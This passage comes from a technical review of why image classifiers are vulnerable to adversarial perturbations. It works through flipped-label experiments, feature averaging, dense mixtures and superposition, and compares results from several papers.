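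Averaging between classes also cannot explain why ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers are fragile, because those classifiers already learn from all ten labels. Even so, merging ten clusters should have a modest effect. By Min and Vidal's estimates, the averaging network and the network with separate units would fail at perturbation sizes that differ by a factor of only about 2.2.

Averaging can explain why ordinary classifiers are fragile only if it happens among patterns within each class. Li and colleagues conjecture that it does, and that real networks may combine "many localized, semantically meaningful" features "into one discriminative but non-robust feature". For a dog, these features might be its nose, ears and legs. To support the conjecture, they cite earlier studies in which training with labelled object parts made recognition systems more robust. Those studies are consistent with the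 conjecture but do not show that networks trained without such labels average the parts.

### The flipped-label experiment on clusters

Clusters also give a simple case in which to work through the flipped-label experiment. The arithmetic here is not from Li and colleagues, and it replaces the averaging network with a linear classifier. As before, k is 100, d is 10,000 and the budget is 15. Let the classifier have the weights

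$$w = \mathbb{E}[yx] = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j y_j \mu_j$$

This vector has length 10. On clean inputs, its score for the correct label averages 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so it is almost always right.

The attack adds −1.5yw to an input with label y, which moves it 15 units against its label. Since w contains each centre at 1% of its strength, the attack adds or subtracts each centre at 1.5% of full strength. The average score for the correct label falls from 100 to −50, and the classifier is almost always wrong.

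The experimenter then gives each attacked input x′ the flipped label t = −y. A new learner that again averages label times input gets

$$\mathbb{E}[t x'] = -w + 1.5w = 0.5w$$

The original inputs contribute −w, because their labels are now wrong, and the perturbations contribute 1.5w. The result points in the same direction as w, so the new learner classifies clean inputs correctly, although every training input still looks like its original cluster. For a general budget ε, the learned weights are

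$$\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{\|w\|} - 1\Big)\, w$$

The factor in front of w is positive exactly when ε is greater than the length of w, which is also when the attack reverses the original classifier's average score.

A learner with one thresholded detector per cluster behaves differently on the same data. An attacked input has a reading of about 9,850 for its original cluster's centre and no more than a few hundred for any other. Only the detector for the original cluster responds, and its response is now paired with the wrong label. The learner therefore gives every detector the wrong sign and misclassifies clean inputs. Both learners fit the flipped training data almost perfectly, so they can't be told apart by training accuracy.

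The experimenter could instead attack the network of detectors. Near an input, only its own detector is active, so the attack simply weakens the input's own centre by 15%. An averaging learner trained on the result has weights of −0.85w. The four combinations give these results:

| Classifier attacked | New learner | Clean inputs after flipped-label training |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Averaging | Right |
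| Averaging | Thresholded detectors | Wrong |
| Thresholded detectors | Averaging | Wrong |
| Thresholded detectors | Thresholded detectors | Wrong |

The two rows with an averaging learner resemble the results on CIFAR-10, where flipped-label training also worked when the source was a standard network and failed in the control, where the source was adversarially trained. If real networks also learn by averaging, we would expect both results.

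A linear learner can give each direction its own weight, so its success on the cluster data correctly indicates that the attack changed something predictive. For linear learners, then, success is still evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation.

Success does not show that the data contain predictive patterns distinct from the robust ones. The only predictive patterns in the cluster data are the hundred centres, and each supports a robust detector. The fragile feature adds these same patterns together without thresholds. In this case Engstrom and colleagues would be right that the attack reverses signals that predict the label, but it would be wrong to describe the inputs as also containing a separate set of faint, non-robust patterns.

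The calculation also weakens the argument that flipped labels prevent robust feature leakage from helping. Engstrom and colleagues illustrated that argument with a single robust feature, but with a hundred patterns, the attack can add a little of each. In an averaging learner, these small amounts add up to 1.5, which outweighs the 1 from the original cluster.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that perturbations of real images also contain features a person can identify, and offers this as a partial explanation of why networks learn from relabelled adversarial images. The finding supports the idea that the perturbations contain pieces of ordinary patterns, but it does not show that networks average those patterns.

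### A theory of learning from perturbations

The cluster calculation is close to a special case of a more general result. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) studies a network with one hidden layer, in the limit of long training on samples that are nearly at right angles to each other. Its units are leaky ReLUs, which pass on a fraction of negative inputs instead of setting them to zero. An earlier theorem shows that the trained network has a linear decision boundary, given by a weighted sum of its training samples.

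An attack on that boundary therefore adds a weighted sum of training samples to the input. The perturbation may look like noise, but it is made of ordinary data. For a network trained on N attacked samples with new labels tₙ, Kumano and colleagues proved that the classification of a new input z depends on the sign of

$$\frac{\sum_n \lambda'_n t_n\,(x_n \cdot z)}{\sum_n \lambda'_n} \;+\; \epsilon\,\frac{\sum_n \lambda_n y_n\,(x_n \cdot z)}{\big\|\sum_n \lambda_n y_n x_n\big\|}$$

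Here xₙ and yₙ are the original samples and labels, and λₙ and λ′ₙ are positive weights that come from training on the original and altered datasets. The part before the plus sign comes from the original samples with their new labels. The part after it comes from the perturbations and has the same sign as the score of a network trained normally. If the weights are equal and the labels are flipped, the expression becomes the cluster formula, (ε/‖v‖ − 1)(v·z), where v is the average of yₙxₙ.

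With random labels, the contributions of the original samples tend to cancel out. Kumano and colleagues prove that, as the number of samples and the dimension grow, the new network agrees with the normal one with probability at least 99.99%. The exceptions are inputs that closely resemble a few training samples and have little in common with the rest. They also prove results for perturbations added to pure noise, where no image content remains to help the learner, and for perturbations that change only a few pixels.

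Flipped labels are harder to explain because the contributions of the original samples no longer cancel. Suppose the samples are at right angles to each other, equally long and evenly divided between the classes. The theorem's condition on the budget then keeps ε well below ‖v‖, so the factor ε/‖v‖ − 1 is negative and the learner misclassifies clean inputs. To explain success with flipped labels, Kumano and colleagues add the assumption that standard classifiers focus on non-robust features. Their main theorem therefore explains the random-label result, which was already the weaker evidence against contamination.

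In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), the same researchers assumed that the network is very wide instead of imposing the condition on the samples. They proved that, under this assumption, perturbations contain enough information about the classes for a network to learn from them, whatever the data distribution.

Kumano and colleagues state that they do not consider whether the perturbations are robust or non-robust features. Their theorems show how a perturbation can carry information about the classes, but not whether that information comes from separate fragile patterns or from fragments of robust ones.

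### Small mixtures in otherwise robust features

A feature can be fragile without being a complete average of robust patterns. In *Feature Purification* (2020), Allen-Zhu and Li describe networks whose units each respond mostly to one pattern but also contain a little of many others. They call these additions dense mixtures.

The data come from d patterns, all at right angles to one another. Each input contains a small number s of these patterns, each with a positive or negative strength, and possibly some noise. The label depends on the sign of a weighted sum of the strengths, so every pattern carries some information about the label.

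A linear classifier of such inputs fails under L2 attacks of order 1/√d, because the attacker can shift all d patterns slightly. If each input contains s patterns, a classifier that ignores weak readings withstands any attack much smaller than 1/√s, because the attacker cannot push enough of the absent patterns past the threshold. With d = 10,000 and s = 28, these sizes are about 0.01 and 0.19, ignoring constants. For comparison, the patterns in a typical input have a combined length of about 1.

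Allen-Zhu and Li prove that after standard training, a two-layer ReLU network classifies clean data almost perfectly, and many of its units each respond strongly to a single pattern. But at every step, gradient descent also adds to each unit a direction that correlates with the label on average, so the units gradually accumulate small amounts of all the other patterns. A clean input contains only a few patterns, so it hardly activates these additions. An attacker can activate them by moving the input slightly along all the patterns at once.

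The trained network therefore has almost no accuracy under attacks slightly smaller than 1/√s. The proof covers infinitely many training examples, so more data does not help. Adversarial training that starts from this network removes the mixtures and makes it robust to attacks of the same size. Allen-Zhu and Li also prove that no linear classifier, low-degree polynomial or neural tangent kernel of the network can achieve meaningful accuracy under such attacks. This may explain why Tsilivis and Kempe had so little success building a robust classifier from kernel features, although the proof applies only to this artificial data.

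Experiments on CIFAR-10 give the theory some support. Allen-Zhu and Li compared the weights of AlexNet and ResNet-34 networks before and after adversarial training. Most units kept nearly the same direction, as the theory predicts. The standard ResNet-34 networks had over 80% accuracy on clean images and 0% under attack. After adversarial training, they had over 65% on clean images and over 42% under attack. Some similarity in the weights is to be expected, however, because adversarial training started from the standard networks.

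A unit with a dense mixture resembles Goh's contaminated feature, since it combines a strong pattern with a faint addition that the attacker exploits. But this addition is useful, because the patterns in it all predict the label. The data also determine their signs, so the same attack works on independently trained networks. In the theoretical model, removing the mixture barely reduces accuracy, because the network already responds strongly and separately to each pattern.

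Feature averaging mixes patterns more fully than the model of Allen-Zhu and Li does, since the units in the network of Li and colleagues have no separate response to any cluster. Adversarial training would have to build new detectors in that network, whereas in the model of Allen-Zhu and Li it only has to clean up existing ones. Both models have at least as many dimensions as patterns and place the patterns at right angles, so a network could represent each one without overlap. The mixing therefore doesn't come from a shortage of dimensions in either model.

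## Interference between features that share neurons

Real networks may have more patterns to represent than dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions, which the paper calls superposition.

"Toy Models of Superposition" uses "feature" to mean a property of the input that a large enough network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. This meaning doesn't depend on labels. Under it, "cat" and "car" are features and their sum is a mixture, whereas the 2019 definition from Ilyas and colleagues counts all three as features.

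### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must store three features, with values x₁, x₂ and x₃ between 0 and 1. It can give each feature a direction in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \qquad v_2 = \big(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big), \qquad v_3 = \big(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\big)$$

The layer stores the pair of numbers h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. To read feature 1, the next layer computes

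$$v_1 \cdot h = x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2 - \tfrac12 x_3$$

Each reading also includes part of the other two features, which is called interference. If only feature 1 is on, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so all three are correct. If features 1 and 2 are both fully on, their readings are only ½ each. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning each is off in most inputs.

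If the directions are the columns of a matrix W, the readings are WᵀWx. Elhage and colleagues point out that without superposition, the row of WᵀW for the first feature is (1, 0, 0, …). With superposition, it looks more like (1, ε, −ε, ε, …), where ε is a small overlap, not the attack budget. Each overlap gives an attacker another way to change the first feature's reading.

### How small changes add up

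An L2 attack can change a reading by at most the attack budget times the length of that row. If n unit-length directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the row has length √(n/m). This length is about 1.22 for three features in two dimensions and 10 for 10,000 features in 100 dimensions.

The larger case, with invented numbers, shows how this makes a network fragile. Any two features typically overlap by about 0.1, positive or negative. If three other features are on, they usually shift the reading by less than 0.3, and a threshold of 0.5 filters out the error.

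Suppose feature 1 is off and the attacker has an L2 budget of 0.1. The best attack raises feature 1 by 0.01 and changes each of the other 9,999 by about 0.001. The reading rises from 0 to 1, as if feature 1 were fully on, and 99% of the rise comes from the other features. Without overlap, the same budget could raise the reading by only 0.1. Storing the features together makes the reading fragile even though each feature is robust on its own, since the attacker cannot come close to switching any of them on or off.

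Suppose also that feature 1 is on in half the inputs and alone determines the label. When read directly, it has a usefulness of 1 and a robust usefulness of 0.8. When read from the shared storage, with about three other features on in each input, it has a usefulness of 0.95 and a robust usefulness of −0.95.

For this label, the stored reading is a contaminated feature in Goh's sense, because the other features do not predict the label. But those features may be useful for other classes, so superposition offers a reason why a network would learn contaminated features. The two-coordinate example offered no such reason, because the learner gained nothing from x₂.

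Elhage and colleagues tested their toy networks with attacks a tenth as large as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. They hesitated to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

### Changing superposition and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for a causal link in both directions. Their toy networks compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct the features. The features are all equally strong and important, so none is more fragile than the others before the network compresses them.

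Gorton and Lewis trained 30 networks on data in which each feature was on in 10% to 100% of inputs. Sparser features led to more superposition, and vulnerability to attack rose with it, except for a dip when networks arranged features in opposite pairs. They could not explain the dip. Varying sparsity changes the data as well as how the networks store features, but Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should, if anything, make attacks harder.

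They then trained networks on equal parts clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks had less superposition and were more robust. In the pair whose overlaps they plotted, the non-robust network had about twice the average interference of the robust one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so the arrangement of the features probably matters as well as their number.

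For real networks, no one has a list of the true features, so Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition or measure it directly. They trained sparse autoencoders on the internal activity of ImageNet networks. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds a layer's activity from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error, which they take as a sign of less superposition. (They call the networks ResNet18, but the layer widths they give, 256 to 2,048, are those of a ResNet-50.)

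They could think of no other cause for the smaller error. But Ilyas and colleagues' account also predicts it, because a network that no longer uses faint signals leaves less for the autoencoder to reconstruct.

PGD attacks also raised the average number of active dictionary entries in the last stage from 126 to 351. This is consistent with the attacks working through many features at once, but an autoencoder trained on ordinary activity might use more entries for any unusual input.

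Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, got a different result from sparse autoencoders. They calculated each dictionary entry's share pᵢ of the total activity and defined the effective number of features as

$$F = e^{-\sum_i p_i \log p_i}$$

F equals the number of entries if all are equally active, and is smaller when a few dominate. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training lowered F by up to half in the early layers but raised it up to fourfold in the deep ones. Across the experiments, small networks with hard tasks tended to lose features, while large networks with easy tasks gained them.

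By this measure, a network can become more robust while its superposition increases. But F depends on the quality of the autoencoder, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons rather than as a literal count. F also does not measure how much the directions overlap, so the network could store the extra features in a less vulnerable arrangement.

### The best attack

*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task in which the correct class can always be calculated. Each class is assigned some of the input values, and the correct class is the one whose values have the largest total. A linear network compresses the input x into a few numbers, h = Wₑx, and gives class c the score w_c·h. An attack succeeds only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct class.

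To raise the score of a target class t relative to the source class s, the best L2 perturbation is

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

This is Goh's attack on a linear feature, with Wₑᵀ(w_t − w_s) as the weight vector, so it holds for any linear network, with or without superposition. Superposition affects which inputs the attack changes. If no class directions overlap, the attack changes only the evidence for the source and target. Otherwise, it can also change evidence for classes unrelated to either.

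In one of their examples, three classes have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1)/√2. An attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, 1 and −1.41, so the evidence for class 3 changes most, even though class 3 is neither the source nor the target. Suppose an input has evidence of 1 for class 1, 0.6 for class 2 and none for class 3. An attack with a budget of 0.21 can make the network answer "class 2", although the evidence is still stronger for class 1 (about 0.90) than for class 2 (about 0.70).

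PGD found perturbations close to the formula's, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This is expected because PGD follows the gradient and the network is linear.

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the network as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. Without compression, the network's scores follow the true totals, so any change to the input that changes its answer also changes the true class. With a two-dimensional layer, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% for two classes to 11.1% for eight.

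These results show that compression alone can create vulnerability. Because this task has no faint signals that predict the label, the results do not show that removing compression would protect a network trained on photographs. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

They also trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the class scores. For each attack, they compared its estimated effect on the scores of uninvolved classes with the effect predicted from the overlaps between class directions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 with a layer of width 2 and 0.16 with a layer of width 10. For a ResNet-50, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.33. So attacks on real networks follow these overlaps when the layer is narrow.

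But widening the layer did little for robustness. The vision transformers gave these results on CIFAR-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255:

| Width of the layer | Average overlap between class directions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues argue from the accuracy figures that the vulnerability is not just a result of lower capacity. The figures also suggest that overlap in this layer is not the main cause, since cutting the overlap fivefold raised accuracy under attack by only 2.3 points. Superposition in earlier layers could still be responsible.

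### Which features adversarial training drops

In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Adam Elimadi tried to connect superposition with the theory of Ilyas and colleagues. He used the toy networks of Gorton and Lewis, but multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and the other 70 by 0.2. He called the strong features robust and the weak ones non-robust. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at all four sparsity levels he tested, while standard training dropped none at the two highest levels.

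The match is less informative than it looks. These networks reconstruct their inputs and have no class labels, so usefulness in the 2019 sense is undefined. A feature counts as non-robust only because it is weak.

The attack budget was 10% of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for the published settings. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while a strong one is at least 4.7 whenever it is on, so the attacker can erase or fake any weak feature but cannot erase a strong one. The 70 weak features together carry only about 0.3% of the squared signal, so the network loses almost nothing by dropping them.

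The experiment shows that adversarial training can discard features that are small compared with the attack. It does not test the assumption that these correspond to the non-robust features of image classifiers. Multiplying the errors on weak features by 900 in the loss would make them matter as much as the strong ones, which would test whether training discards them because they are weak or because they matter little to the loss.

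The study also reports that the dropped features interfere more than the kept ones, but its formula, as printed, measures overlaps between neurons instead of features. W has 20 rows, one per neuron, and 100 columns, one per feature. The formula uses WWᵀ, a 20-by-20 matrix, so it gives 20 totals, which cannot be sorted into kept and dropped features. Overlaps between features require WᵀW, which is 100 by 100.

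This may be a misprint, since the text describes a total for each column. Even the correct matrix would give little information about the dropped features, because the study rescales W before measuring overlaps. A feature counts as dropped if its direction vector is shorter than 0.01, and rescaling vectors that short could magnify leftover noise. These problems do not affect the count of 70, which depends only on the vectors' lengths.

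### Fragile data or fragile storage

One explanation of adversarial examples is that the data contain faint signals that predict the label, so any network that uses them is open to attack. The other is that the way a network packs its features together makes it fragile, even if each feature would be hard to change on its own. Both can explain why adversarial training might reduce superposition. The network could end up storing fewer features because it stops using the faint signals, or because limiting interference leaves less room.

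If overlapping storage makes a network fragile, then a network that kept the same features but stored them without overlap in every layer should become robust without losing accuracy on clean images. It should stay fragile if the cause is the data. Widening a single layer, as in the vision transformers, does not distinguish between these explanations.

They also lead to different predictions for the flipped-label dataset (D_det). In the example with 10,000 features in 100 dimensions, feature 1 decides the label. An attack that switches on the reading of feature 1 changes the 100 stored numbers by exactly v₁, as would really switching on the feature. The dataset therefore looks correctly labelled to a second learner that stores the features in the same arrangement, and that learner classifies clean inputs correctly.

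If the second learner arranges the features independently, the small changes to the other features mostly cancel out in its reading of feature 1. That feature still has almost its original value, so the learner connects it with the wrong label and misclassifies clean inputs. A learner with a separate neuron for every feature fails for the same reason. But if the attack reverses a faint signal that predicts the label, as in the earlier example of x₁ + 3x₃, the second learner can succeed with any arrangement that lets it detect the signal:

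| What the attack changes | Same arrangement | Different arrangement | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated features that interfere | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| A faint signal that predicts the label | Right | Right | Right |

Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks learn from flipped labels because attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". In this example, those combinations help only a learner whose features share neurons in a matching way. They could help other learners if the interfering features also predicted the target class, but then the attack would be changing real evidence about the label, as Ilyas and colleagues hold.

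Whether networks arrange features in the same way depends partly on the data. In the artificial task, Stevinson and colleagues found that 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the features were independent, 33% when features came in correlated pairs, and 98% when correlations across all the classes pushed every network towards the same arrangement. They also proved that rotating a whole arrangement doesn't change the best attack, because that attack depends only on the overlaps between features.

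On CIFAR-10, vision transformers trained from different random starting weights had similar overlaps between class directions, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.99. Shared interference could therefore help explain why flipped-label training works on that dataset, even between different model architectures.

One could test this by varying the width of the second network. If shared interference explains the result, a wider network whose features overlap less should learn less from the flipped labels. If the attack instead changes signals in the data, the extra width should not reduce what the network learns.

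Pretrained networks offer another test. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, the arrangement of the CIFAR-10 classes varied randomly from run to run. If shared interference matters at that layer, flipped-label training should work less well between such networks. Researchers would have to pretrain the two networks separately, since otherwise both networks would start with the same features in their earlier layers.
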